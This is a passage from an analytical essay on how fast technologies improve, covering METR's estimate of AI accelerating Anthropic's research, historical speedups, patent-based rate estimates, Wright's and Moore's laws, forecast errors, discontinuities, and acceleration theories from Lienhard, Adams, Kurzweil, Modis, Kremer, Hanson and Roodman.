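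These factors compare rates of improvement in test scores, so they don't show that researchers finished their work in half the time. They also include gains from sources other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the factor from AI alone is about 1.7, less than a doubling.

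*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. In informal staff polls in October, employees reported working up to 12 times faster, but one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same factor, and METR gave the polls little weight.

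Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower than METR's. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

METR's assessment is more independent than a company's own report. METR accepts no payment for such work, though Anthropic and other developers give it access to their models. But outsiders can't fully check the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying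 the details could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

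## How the rates compare across technologies

The historical cases involve different kinds of time and cover periods from eight months to several decades, so comparing their annual rates requires a common rule for choosing start and end dates. Each period in the table runs from the last available measurement before a new method came into general use to the first available one afterwards.

| Task and change of method | Old and new time | Dates | Factor | Annual rate | Kind of time | Record or typical |
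|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford chassis, stationary to chain-driven line | 12 h 28 min → 1 h 33 min | Aug 1913–Apr 1914 | 8.0 | 2,200% | Labour | Monthly average, then one day |
| News from Liverpool to New York, steamer to cable | 10 → 1.3 working days | 1865–66 to 1866–67 | 7.7 | 670% | Elapsed | Typical |
| Calculation, mechanical to electronic | Power rating 18 → 1,670 | 1900–39 to 1940s | 93 | 21% | Throughput | Median machine |
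| Atlantic crossing, liner to aircraft | 5 days → 15 h | 1929–46 | 8 | 13% | Elapsed | Fast scheduled services |
| Whole Model T, before and after the line | Hours cut by two-thirds | 1909–19 | 3 | 12% | Labour | Typical |
| New York to Chicago, before and after railways | 19 → 2 days | 1830–57 | 9.5 | 9% | Elapsed | Roughly typical |
| London to Manchester, coach to train | 21 → 7.2 h | 1836–50 | 2.9 | 8% | Elapsed | Typical |
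| Manufacturing operations, hand to machine | Varies by product | 27 years apart on average | 5.8 | 7% | Labour | Leading factories |
| Atlantic crossing, sail to steam | 41.7 → 16 days | 1853–69 | 2.6 | 6% | Elapsed | Typical |

The Ford chassis and the Atlantic cable rank highest mainly because someone happened to measure them just before and just after the change. If Ford had kept improving at 2,200% a year, assembling a chassis would have taken about 4 minutes by April 1915, down from 93 minutes in April 1914.

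Changing the start date of one case is enough to rearrange the ranking. Suppose the period for Atlantic news begins in 1820, when the fastest news from New York took 23 days to reach London. The factor roughly doubles, to more than 15, because it now includes the gains from better ships. But the rate falls from 670% to about 6% a year, and the cable drops from second place to roughly level with the last. (The comparison is approximate, since the 1820 figure is a shortest delay and the later one an average in the other direction.)

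The speedup factors vary much less than the annual rates. Eight of the nine lie between 2.6 and 9.5, so even a famous change of method usually made a task less than ten times faster. Calculation is the exception, and it also kept improving quickly. Computing power rose by a further factor of 25 to 70 in each of the following three decades, whereas trains gained less than 1% a year after 1850 and jets have not become faster since the 1960s. For most of the table, then, the annual rate is the gain from a single replacement averaged over the years between two measurements, so it would be a poor forecast of the next decade.

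### Measured rates for 28 technologies

Nearly all of these cases are well known because the gains were large. To learn how fast technologies usually improve, researchers need samples that include technologies regardless of how famous they are.

Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues measured how fast 28 technologies improved over decades. They define a technology by its function and the knowledge behind it, so magnetic and optical information storage count as two technologies. The measured rates range from 3% to 65% a year (Basnet and Magee, 2016, *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*).

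Each percentage is a rate k, where performance after t years is e^(kt) times its starting value. A k of 3% is a compound gain of about 3% a year, but a k of 65% is a gain of 92% a year. Performance doubles in just over a year at the highest rate and in 23 years at the lowest.

Most of the transport records would fall below that range. The speed record for Atlantic liners rose by 1.5% a year, and the speed of ordinary British trains rose by 0.8% a year. Shipowners and railways were trying to improve more than speed, so these figures probably understate how much ships and trains improved overall.

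Basnet and Magee propose two reasons why rates differ so much. One is how strongly a product's parts affect each other. A computer chip only has to handle information, so designers can improve one part without disturbing the rest. A machine that transmits power is harder to improve one part at a time, because its parts have to match each other and each change can cause side effects such as waste heat. The other is how performance depends on size. Doubling the size of a blast furnace, for example, cuts costs by about 40%. The explanation fits the general pattern that electronics improve quickly and machinery slowly, but it is a model, and Basnet and Magee call for further tests of its predictions.

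### Estimates from patents

The measured technologies account for less than 15% of US patents. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to estimate rates for nearly all the others. They worked in three steps:

1. **Sorting the patents.** The US patent office used two classification systems, one American and one international. Singh and colleagues treated the patents that shared a class in both systems as a possible technology. They discarded overlaps that were smaller than chance would produce. For instance, only 2 patents belonged to both image projectors and electrical switchboards, when chance alone would give about 9. They also dropped groups of fewer than 100 patents. This left 1,757 technologies, which contain 97% of the 5.1 million patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015.
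2. **Measuring centrality.** A patent is central if it often lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. The researchers compared each patent with randomly reshuffled citations, so that older patents and those in busy fields would have no automatic advantage. The result is a score between 0 and 1.
3. **Converting centrality to a rate.** They used 30 technologies with known rates to fit a formula, which gives

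k = e^(6.22X − 4.97)

where X is the average centrality of a technology's patents. (The full formula has a further correction for converting from logarithms.) An X of 0.4 gives 8% a year, 0.5 gives 15% and 0.6 gives 29%, so each extra 0.1 nearly doubles the estimate.

Most technologies improve slowly. The mean estimate is 19% a year, but a few very fast technologies raise it, and more than 60% of the estimates are below 12.5%. Only 201 of the 1,757 technologies exceed 36.5%, the rate Singh and colleagues use for computer chips. More than half of those 201 are in computing and communications, a category that contains only a tenth of the technologies.

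| Technology | Estimated rate (k) |
|---|---|
| Client-server network software | 228.8% |
| Optical fibre transmission | 44.9% |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% |
| Electric motors | 8.8% |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% |
| Candles | 2.8% |
| Mechanical hair removal | 1.9% |

The number of patents in a technology explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. If patents are a fair measure of research effort, technologies that attract more effort do not improve much faster.

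The main check on these estimates comes from earlier work by Triulzi and colleagues on the 30 measured technologies, in which a very similar measure of centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the true rate. Centrality therefore accounted for about 64% of the variation, which is impressive for a measure that uses no performance data but still leaves room for large errors on any one technology. Singh and colleagues also point out that the distribution of their estimates has a similar shape to distributions of measured rates. This is weaker support, because a method could get the general shape right while misplacing many technologies.

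The highest estimates are the least trustworthy. An exponent of 228.8% would mean that network software improves almost tenfold every year, or about nine billionfold in a decade. That is far above the highest measured rate, 65%, and the estimate is hard to check because few long performance records exist for software. Researchers did measure software in the tests of mathematical solvers, where better algorithms brought gains of 12% to 22% a year.

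The patent estimates also cannot be used to test the claim that each technology improves at a steady rate. The method gives each technology a single rate for the whole period, which assumes that the rate was constant. Testing the claim requires cost or performance records for many separate years.

### Improvement with time or with output

Two rules of thumb differ on whether technologies improve with time or with practice. Moore's law, in its general form, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law is that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. It is named after a Wright who studied aircraft manufacturing in 1936, not the Commissioner of Labor. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), the cost of the Model T also followed Wright's law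 quite well.

Wright's law and Moore's law lead to the same forecast if cumulative production grows at a steady rate. Suppose the cost of a product falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. If cumulative production doubles every four years, the cost falls by 5.4% a year, which matches a version of Moore's law in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. If it doubles every two years, the annual fall is 10.6%. Researchers can tell the two laws apart only when production surges or stalls.

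In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared the two laws on 51 products and found that they usually forecast about equally well. Production of most products had grown so smoothly that neither law was likely to forecast much better than the other. The test also favored Wright's law, because the researchers based its forecasts on actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

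The choice matters for policy. If Wright's law describes cause and effect, a government can make a technology cheaper sooner by buying more of it, but if only time matters, buying more will not help. Causation can also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when its price falls, and a smooth historical record cannot separate these effects.

Wartime production is more informative because orders changed abruptly. Singh and colleagues cite a later study by Lafond and others, which found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the falling costs of American military products in the Second World War. That suggests each law accounts for about half of the fall in costs, at least for goods of that kind.

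### How well steady rates predict costs

In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several rivals by using old data to forecast costs that were already known. *Technological Parasitism* (2019), a paper on measuring technological change, quotes their conclusion that Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was "not far behind". The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly by about 2.5% for each extra year of the forecast, so the logarithmic error rose roughly with the square of the number of years ahead.

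Farmer and Lafond tested Moore's law more thoroughly on similar data in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They began with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The table shows some of their rates, converted to the yearly increase in what a dollar buys.

| Technology | Years of data | Annual improvement rate |
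|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 132% |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 79% |
| Transistors | 38 | 65% |
| Solar panels | 34 | 11% |
| Cars (US) | 21 | 8% |
| Polystyrene | 26 | 6% |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% |

These rates measure changes in cost, so they are not directly comparable with the speed-ups in travel or manufacturing. They also mostly leave out changes in quality. A modern television does far more than an early one, for example, and most of that improvement does not show up in a series based only on price.

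To test the steady-rate claim, Farmer and Lafond picked a past year and forecast later costs using only the previous six years of data. They assumed that the average yearly change over those six years would continue. They did this for every possible starting year and for horizons of up to 20 years, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a technology that has a bad decade doesn't tend to return to its old trend line. It resumes its usual pace from wherever it has ended up. If a forecaster uses m yearly changes to look τ years ahead, the average squared error grows approximately in proportion to

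τ + τ²/m

Forecast errors come from future shocks and from not knowing the true rate, since six years of data may cover an unusually good or bad period. Uncertainty about the rate causes most of the error at long horizons. With five yearly changes, the typical error at 20 years is about nine times the error at one year.

The actual forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. But they were larger than purely random shocks would produce, so Farmer and Lafond had to assume that good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. They set the strength of that tendency to match the errors, which partly explains why the predicted and actual sizes agree so closely. Progress at the longest horizons was also slightly slower than forecast, though only a few series were long enough to show this.

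The best evidence for steady rates is that Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved when they used more history, up to 16 yearly changes. The errors shrank by about as much as they should if each technology had kept its own constant rate. If rates had been drifting, the older data would have become misleading.

Forecasts can be very uncertain even when a technology improves at a steady rate. The price of solar panels had been falling by about 10% a year and was 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, but with a 95% chance that the price will be anywhere between about 2 cents and $1.18, and a 5% chance that panels will be no cheaper than in 2013. Technologies that improve faster are usually even harder to predict, because their prices vary more around the trend from year to year.

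Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including crude oil, corn and nuclear power, whose costs rose or did not clearly fall. Someone choosing a technology in advance would not know whether it belonged with these 13 or the 53 they kept. The result therefore supports a steady rate for technologies that are improving, but it doesn't show that every technology improves.

Most of the series also cover short periods, often only 15 or 20 years. Farmer and Lafond note that computing has sped up over longer periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less. The historical cases fit this limit, since both computing and the journey from London to Manchester changed pace sharply when a new technology took over. The claim of a steady rate is well supported for one technology over a decade or two, but much less so for a task that passes from one technology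 to the next.

### The search for sudden jumps

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs, looking for discontinuities, or jumps that a steady rate would not predict. It found 88 in 20 of them, including 39 large ones, each equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate.

Only 14 of the 39 large jumps were also robust. For the others, the earlier data were often too sparse or noisy to establish a trend. The 14 robust jumps appeared in 12 trends and came from ten events, including the two Atlantic cables, the first non-stop Atlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons. Grace (2020), who summarised the project, would be surprised if corrections to the data added or removed more than three events.

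Large jumps happen, but technologies usually improve without them. Jumps supplied 14% of all the progress in an average trend, and the share is probably lower in other technologies, because the ones studied were picked as likely to have jumps.

The count also depends heavily on what AI Impacts measured:

| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities | Large discontinuities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
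| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of a product, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

A feature is something desirable that isn't the main purpose of the product. An engineer can produce a huge jump in one feature by giving up others. The *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. Measures of performance are closer to what users want, and none of the six had a large jump. This suggests that large jumps are less common in performance than in features, though six trends are too few to prove it. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of that energy.

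The same event can count more than once when measures are related. The 1919 flight is a discontinuity in both passenger travel and the delivery of military payloads. Four of the ten events behind the large, robust jumps come from three measures of transatlantic speed.

How far telecommunications jumped ahead of its trend depends heavily on the measure. The first Atlantic cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in the speed of a short message. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no discontinuity of even ten years between 1840 and 2015 in the amount of information a system could carry multiplied by the distance it could carry it.

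That result also depends on the fitted curve. Optical fibre, which replaced copper cables from the 1970s, was 27 years ahead of the earlier trend if progress had been exponential, but less than ten years ahead if the percentage rate had been rising, which AI Impacts considers the better fit. Since January 2023, the AI Impacts page has carried a warning that it contains uncorrected errors. According to the warning, these probably don't affect the overall conclusion, but the exact figure of 27 years is best treated with caution.

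Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. Part of this link comes from the method. AI Impacts explains that it usually waits for two fast results in a row before it accepts that a trend has a new, higher rate. Until then it compares each result with the old, slower rate, so the start of any faster period is likely to count as a jump.

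The record for a task can also jump when no single technology has. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 mph, roughly the speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump. Aircraft then improved for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, because none could fly far enough without stopping. By the time one could, aircraft were four times as fast as ships.

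Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957. A missile that coasts most of the way has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean, so rockets could not make the trip until they were much faster than aircraft. When they could, the shortest time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace argues that someone could have predicted this jump from rocket speeds, though not from the record for aircraft.

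## Whether technological progress itself accelerates

The most direct attempt to show that newer technologies improve faster than older ones is a 1979 paper by John Lienhard, the mechanical engineer whose data on record train speeds appeared earlier. He proposed a formula that uses the date a technology began to predict how fast it will improve.

### Lienhard's formula

Lienhard asked how many times better a technology becomes in 30 years, which he took to be an engineer's working life. If that number is n, quality after t years is

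Q = Q₀ × n^(t/30)

A technology that doubles in quality over a career has an n of 2 and improves by 2.3% a year. He also gave each technology a time constant, T = 30/ln n, which is the number of years the technology takes to become e (about 2.7) times better.

He included a technology only if it required more than a few inventions, engineers badly wanted to improve the quantity being measured, and only their ingenuity limited that quantity. He left out the span of bridges, the height of buildings and the size of ships because he doubted that anyone wanted size for its own sake. That left 14 examples. The annual rates below are calculated from n, and the last column shows what his formula gives for the starting date.

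| Technology and measure | Data | n | Annual rate | T in years | T by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95 | 2.3% | 45.1 | 40 |
| Steam power, efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 | 3.1% | 32.6 | 40 |
| Human flight, height | 1792–1961 | 2.64 | 3.3% | 31.0 | 40 |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 | 2.1% | 48.5 | 40 |
| Wells, depth | 1841–1962 | 2.52 | 3.1% | 32.5 | 31 |
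| Refrigeration, coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5 | 11% | 9.8 | 18 |
| Diving vehicles, depth | 1865–1960 | 3.46 | 4.2% | 24.2 | 16 |
| Electric bulbs, light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4 | 6.4% | 16.1 | 10 |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 13 | 9.4 |
| Radio, frequency | 1896–1960 | 18,500 | 39% | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–57 | 807 | 25% | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Particle accelerators, energy | 1930–60 | 10⁵ | 47% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
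| Computers, bits per addition time | 1945–70 | 10¹² | 151% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Circuits, number of components | 1959–76 | 2 × 10⁹ | 104% | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Lienhard concluded that a technology keeps the same rate once it is under way. He also concluded that everything begun before the 1830s improved at about the same pace, with a time constant of around 40 years, while later technologies started out faster and faster. For those he fitted

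T ≈ 40 × e^(−(t − 1832)/35.8)

where t is the year the technology began. The correlation was 0.92. His explanation was that professional engineers and research laboratories had appeared, and that people who saw technology improving came to demand faster improvement from the next one. If the trend continued, he wrote, devices invented in 1979 should become 5 million times better every decade.

### What happened after 1979

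No technology with a reliable record seems to have come close. DNA sequencing is probably the best candidate, since Frederick Sanger published his widely used method in 1977. In Farmer and Lafond's data, a dollar bought 132% more sequencing each year, which is a factor of about 4,500 in a decade. The fastest of the 28 technologies that Magee's group measured gained about 670-fold. (The patent-based estimate for network software would pass 5 million easily, but no performance record supports it.)

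The next table applies the formula to technologies that the 1979 paper did not cover, or that had only just started by then. Lienhard did not make these rough calculations, and the starting dates are debatable.

| Technology and measure | Began | Doubling time by the formula | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon solar panels, capacity per dollar | 1954 | 11 months | 6.6 years |
| Chips, components since 1971 | 1959 | 10 months | 2 years |
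| Spacecraft, working life | 1959 | 10 months | 7 years |
| DNA sequencing, output per dollar | 1977 | 6 months | 10 months |
| AI, METR's time horizon | 2019 | 55 days | 89 to 196 days |

All five improved more slowly than the formula predicts. The spacecraft figure comes from *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021), which plots the lifespan of each craft sent to another body, such as the Moon or a planet, against the date it stopped working. The seven-year doubling time may overstate how fast the technology improved, because lifespans plotted this way were bound to rise at first. The first craft in the data, Luna 1, flew in 1959, so one that stopped working in 1965 cannot have lasted more than about six years. For NASA's missions since the early 1990s, Berleant and colleagues found a doubling time of 17 years.

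The AI comparison is the loosest of the five. A time horizon may not measure "quality" in Lienhard's sense, and 2019 is only the year METR's series starts. If the technology is the neural network, which dates from the late 1950s, the formula gives a doubling time of about 300 days, and AI has improved faster than that. Because the formula can be wrong in either direction depending on the start date chosen, it isn't much use for forecasting.

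Lienhard's 1979 formula would have failed before long in any case, because it implies that a technology begun in 2019 would improve a hundredfold every year and by a factor of about 10²⁰ in a decade. Some of the figures in his later University of Houston radio talk, *Double in a Lifetime*, are less extreme. He put the gain per generation at fourfold 30 years after 1840 and eightfold after what seems to be another 30, whereas the formula gives about ninefold for 1870 and 150-fold for 1900. Yet he also said in the talk that the quality of new technologies now doubles in months, a rate that the progression from fourfold to eightfold would not reach until much later.

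### Do technologies keep their rates?

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts support Lienhard's other finding over a decade or two, but the finding does badly over longer periods. His land-speed series ended with a car that reached 614 mph in 1965. At an n of 1.86, the record should have been almost 1,200 mph by 1997. The car that took the record that year reached 763 mph, and nobody has beaten it since. The number of components on a chip was doubling every year in his data, but over the next quarter-century it doubled about every two years.

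Lienhard's definitions keep most such cases from counting against his finding. He called a technology "complete" once further inventions could no longer improve it indefinitely, and he applied the term to steam power, whose efficiency flattened after about 1850. He also allowed that a technology might stop improving because people had lost the motivation, as he suspected they had with aircraft speed. Both descriptions are sensible, but if every slowdown is attributed to completeness or lost motivation, the claim that technologies keep improving at the same rate becomes true more or less by definition.

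### How the examples shape the result

Whether the formula holds also depends on what counts as one technology. The land-speed series runs from a steam carriage through railway locomotives to jet-powered cars, and is treated as a single technology begun around 1800. Aircraft and rockets are treated as new technologies. If the petrol car or the jet car were also counted as new, they would be late technologies with the old, slow rate, which would contradict the formula.

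Starting dates raise the same problem. The series for the height people have reached starts with balloons in the 1790s, and its time constant of 31 years fits the early group well. But Lienhard says hardly anything happened until breathing equipment arrived in the twentieth century, and he fitted the rate to 1923–57. A technology that began in 1923 should have a time constant of about 3 years, a tenth of the 31 he found.

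The newest technologies also had the shortest records. The factor of 10¹² for computers extrapolates 25 years of data to 30, and the factor of 2 billion for circuits extrapolates 17 years of data to 30. The clock series covers five centuries, including long periods when clocks hardly improved. Technologies can improve very quickly at first and then slow down. In 1783, balloonists in Paris rose to 84 feet on 15 October and to 9,000 feet on 1 December, a doubling time of one week. That rate would have made ballooning look like the fastest-improving technology in history, but balloonists got little higher over the next century and a half.

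The measured rate of progress also depends on the measure chosen. "Bits per addition time" appears to multiply a computer's memory by its speed, so it combines two improvements. It grew 151% a year, far faster than the 55 to 60% that Nordhaus found for computing power in the 1950s and 1960s, even though his index also gives memory some weight.

Perhaps the most serious problem is that the late examples are a different kind of technology from the early ones. Four of the last five are electronic or electrical, while the four earliest are clocks, engines, vehicles and balloons. Magee's group found that technologies for handling information generally improve faster than machinery. If so, Lienhard's curve could mostly reflect that people invented electronics late, and wouldn't show that a pump or battery invented today improves faster than one invented in 1900. The other examples show some sign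 of acceleration, since refrigeration, aircraft and rockets all improved faster than clocks, but well drilling and diving improved only slightly faster, if at all. Fourteen examples are too few to separate the effect of date from that of type of technology.

### Henry Adams and the square root of history

The idea of a law of acceleration is older than Lienhard. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904, the American historian Henry Adams used coal to measure how fast society was changing. He estimated that the power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, which would be a 64-fold increase. He also thought that the power people got from each ton had risen three- or fourfold over those sixty years, so by his figures the tonnage must have doubled only every 14 or 15 years.

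Doubling every ten years is steady growth of 7% a year, not acceleration. Adams got acceleration by adding earlier centuries, for which he had no data, and assuming that power doubled more slowly then, perhaps every 25 or 50 years. He acknowledged this, writing that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He also extrapolated his figures for ocean steamers, starting from the 30,000 horsepower available in 1905 and halving it every ten years to reach 234 horsepower in 1835. He declared this accurate enough for his purposes.

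In an essay he finished in 1909, reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams divided history into phases, each with a length in years equal to the square root of the previous one's. The mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would therefore last about 17½ years, and the "ethereal" phase about four, which would bring human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

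Both dates have passed. The calculation could not have worked anyway, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The square root of 300 years is 17 years if calculated in years, 60 months (5 years) if calculated in months, and 1.73 centuries (173 years) if calculated in centuries. Adams offered the scheme for physicists to correct, and it is probably fairest to read it as a metaphor.

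### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known modern version of this idea in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. He also argued that when one method reaches its limits, as he expected shrinking transistors to do by 2019, another takes over. He estimated that the overall rate doubles every ten years and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He predicted that progress would eventually become too fast for unaided humans to follow, and he called that point the Singularity.

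The 20,000 years depends on a slightly generous way of adding up. If the rate doubles smoothly every ten years, a century contains

(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

of progress at the starting rate. To get 20,000 one has to credit every decade with the speed reached only at its end. The same shortcut gives his claim that a century of progress would take just 25 years, since 10 years at double speed, 10 at four times and 5 at eight times add up to 100. With smooth doubling, those 25 years contain only 67.

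That difference matters much less than what "a year of progress" means. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* calculates that the claim implies 7% more progress each year than the year before, and calls it wildly wrong if progress means human knowledge or well-being. National output can at least be measured, and its recent growth looks steady. According to Freethink's *Why progress was so slow, for so long*, British output has grown at a roughly constant percentage rate for two centuries, although the same article finds gradual acceleration over all of human history.

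Kurzweil's strongest evidence is computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. This agrees fairly well with Jim Gray's figures, and a later statistical test supports it. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six measures: how much information people could store, transmit and process, and what each cost. Most of the series went back to the nineteenth century. They fitted a family of curves that includes steady exponential growth as a special case, and for all six measures they could reject that special case in favour of growth with shrinking doubling times.

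They could not tell which kind of faster growth it was. Three models fitted the data about equally well: a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, a single switch from one steady growth rate to a higher one, and Kurzweil's model, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Beyond the data, the models diverged enormously. The estimated date at which the first curve reaches infinity was too uncertain to mean anything.

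Nagy and colleagues also used only the best performance at each date, and their series move from punch cards to magnetic disks and from mechanical calculators to microchips. So the acceleration could come from a succession of technologies, each improving at its own steady rate. That would support the broad idea behind Lienhard's formula, at least within computing. However, computing has not kept accelerating. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, around when the data end, and the speed of a single processor core rose by only 16% a year in the two decades after Kurzweil wrote.

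Other technologies fit this pattern less well. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* reports that the energy needed to make steel fell by 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010, and that the fuel efficiency of new American cars improved by 2.5% a year between 1973 and 2014. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* says that Kurzweil seems to have chosen the technologies that fitted and ignored the many that did not.

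### Picking milestones

Kurzweil also based his argument on the shrinking intervals between major events, from the first cells to the internet. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he presented 15 lists of such events as independent evidence. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled the lists, objected. He explains in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that he had collected 14 lists and that the fifteenth was his own average of 13 of them. Two of the 14 were not independent, because one consisted of his own guesses and another had come without dates, which he filled in himself. One came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Only one, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole period with its own dates.

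Even careful, independent lists could show acceleration that isn't there. Suppose people remember one great event from about 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so history appears to accelerate towards the present. But someone who followed the same rule in 1600 would have found history accelerating towards 1600. Recent events are easier to tell apart and better documented, so the entries on such lists nearly always cluster near the end. The layout of a timeline can reinforce the effect. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) stretches the scale after 1800 to show the many inventions that followed. It discloses this and shows the same history on an even scale in an appendix.

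The same kind of evidence can support the opposite conclusion. *You Call this Progress?* imagines moving one person from 1885 to 1950 and another from 1950 to 2015, and argues that the first would be far more bewildered. This thought experiment measures progress no better than the milestone lists do, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on which changes one considers.

Modis instead proposes that growth always follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which looks exponential early on and then slows towards a ceiling. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update to his original forecast, reports that an exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The logistic curve predicts the next one around 2033. The missing milestones are some evidence against the exponential trend, but they depend on Modis's judgement of what counts as a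 milestone, and people who work on smartphones or neural networks may well disagree.

In 2006 Modis wrongly predicted that the number of transistors on a chip could rise by a factor of at most about 30 before reaching its ceiling. A chip that had kept up with Moore's law since the Pentium 4 would have had roughly 340 million transistors that year. Apple's M3 Ultra, released in 2025, has 184 billion, which is more than 500 times as many, or well over 200 times as many if only one of its two joined chips is counted. Modis is right that exponential growth must stop somewhere, but a logistic curve fitted to early growth gives very little information about where.

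### Models in which growth feeds on itself

Economists have a more careful version of the acceleration claim, based on population and output instead of milestones. In a 1993 paper, Michael Kremer started from the idea that more people have more ideas. If each person is equally likely to invent something that everyone can then use, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. For most of history, he assumed, better technology fed more people without making them richer. Population therefore grew at a rate proportional to its own size:

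dP/dt = aP²

The solution is P = 1/(a(T − t)), a hyperbola that reaches infinity at date T. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the number of years left until T.

The population estimates Kremer used fit this quite well up to the 1960s. He also found a sort of natural experiment in the rising seas that cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa when the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them. He found roughly that order, with the Old World most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is only suggestive, because the four regions differ in many ways besides population.

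The simple hyperbola no longer fits world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to the data and calculated, partly as a provocation, that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Their formula implied growth of more than 50% a year in 2025, but actual growth was less than 1%, because richer people had fewer children. Kremer's full model allows for this by letting fertility fall once incomes are high enough, after which better technology no longer speeds up population growth.

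The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that world output had grown in a series of steady stages with sudden changes between them. In rounded figures he gave later, output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in industrial society. The doubling time fell by a factor of 250 at the first transition and about 67 at the second. Another change of similar size would cut it to between three weeks and three months. Hanson called the evidence for this weak, and it does rest on only two earlier transitions.

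David Roodman revived the smooth version in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He let the growth rate rise with total output and added random shocks, so the model gives a range of possible histories instead of a single curve. When the model is fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, its median path reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman read this as a sign that the world economy is unstable in the long run and that people should not assume steady growth will continue, not as a literal forecast. But growth in recent decades has been slower than his model predicted. World output grew about 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% a year more recently, whereas self-reinforcing growth should have sped up as the economy grew.

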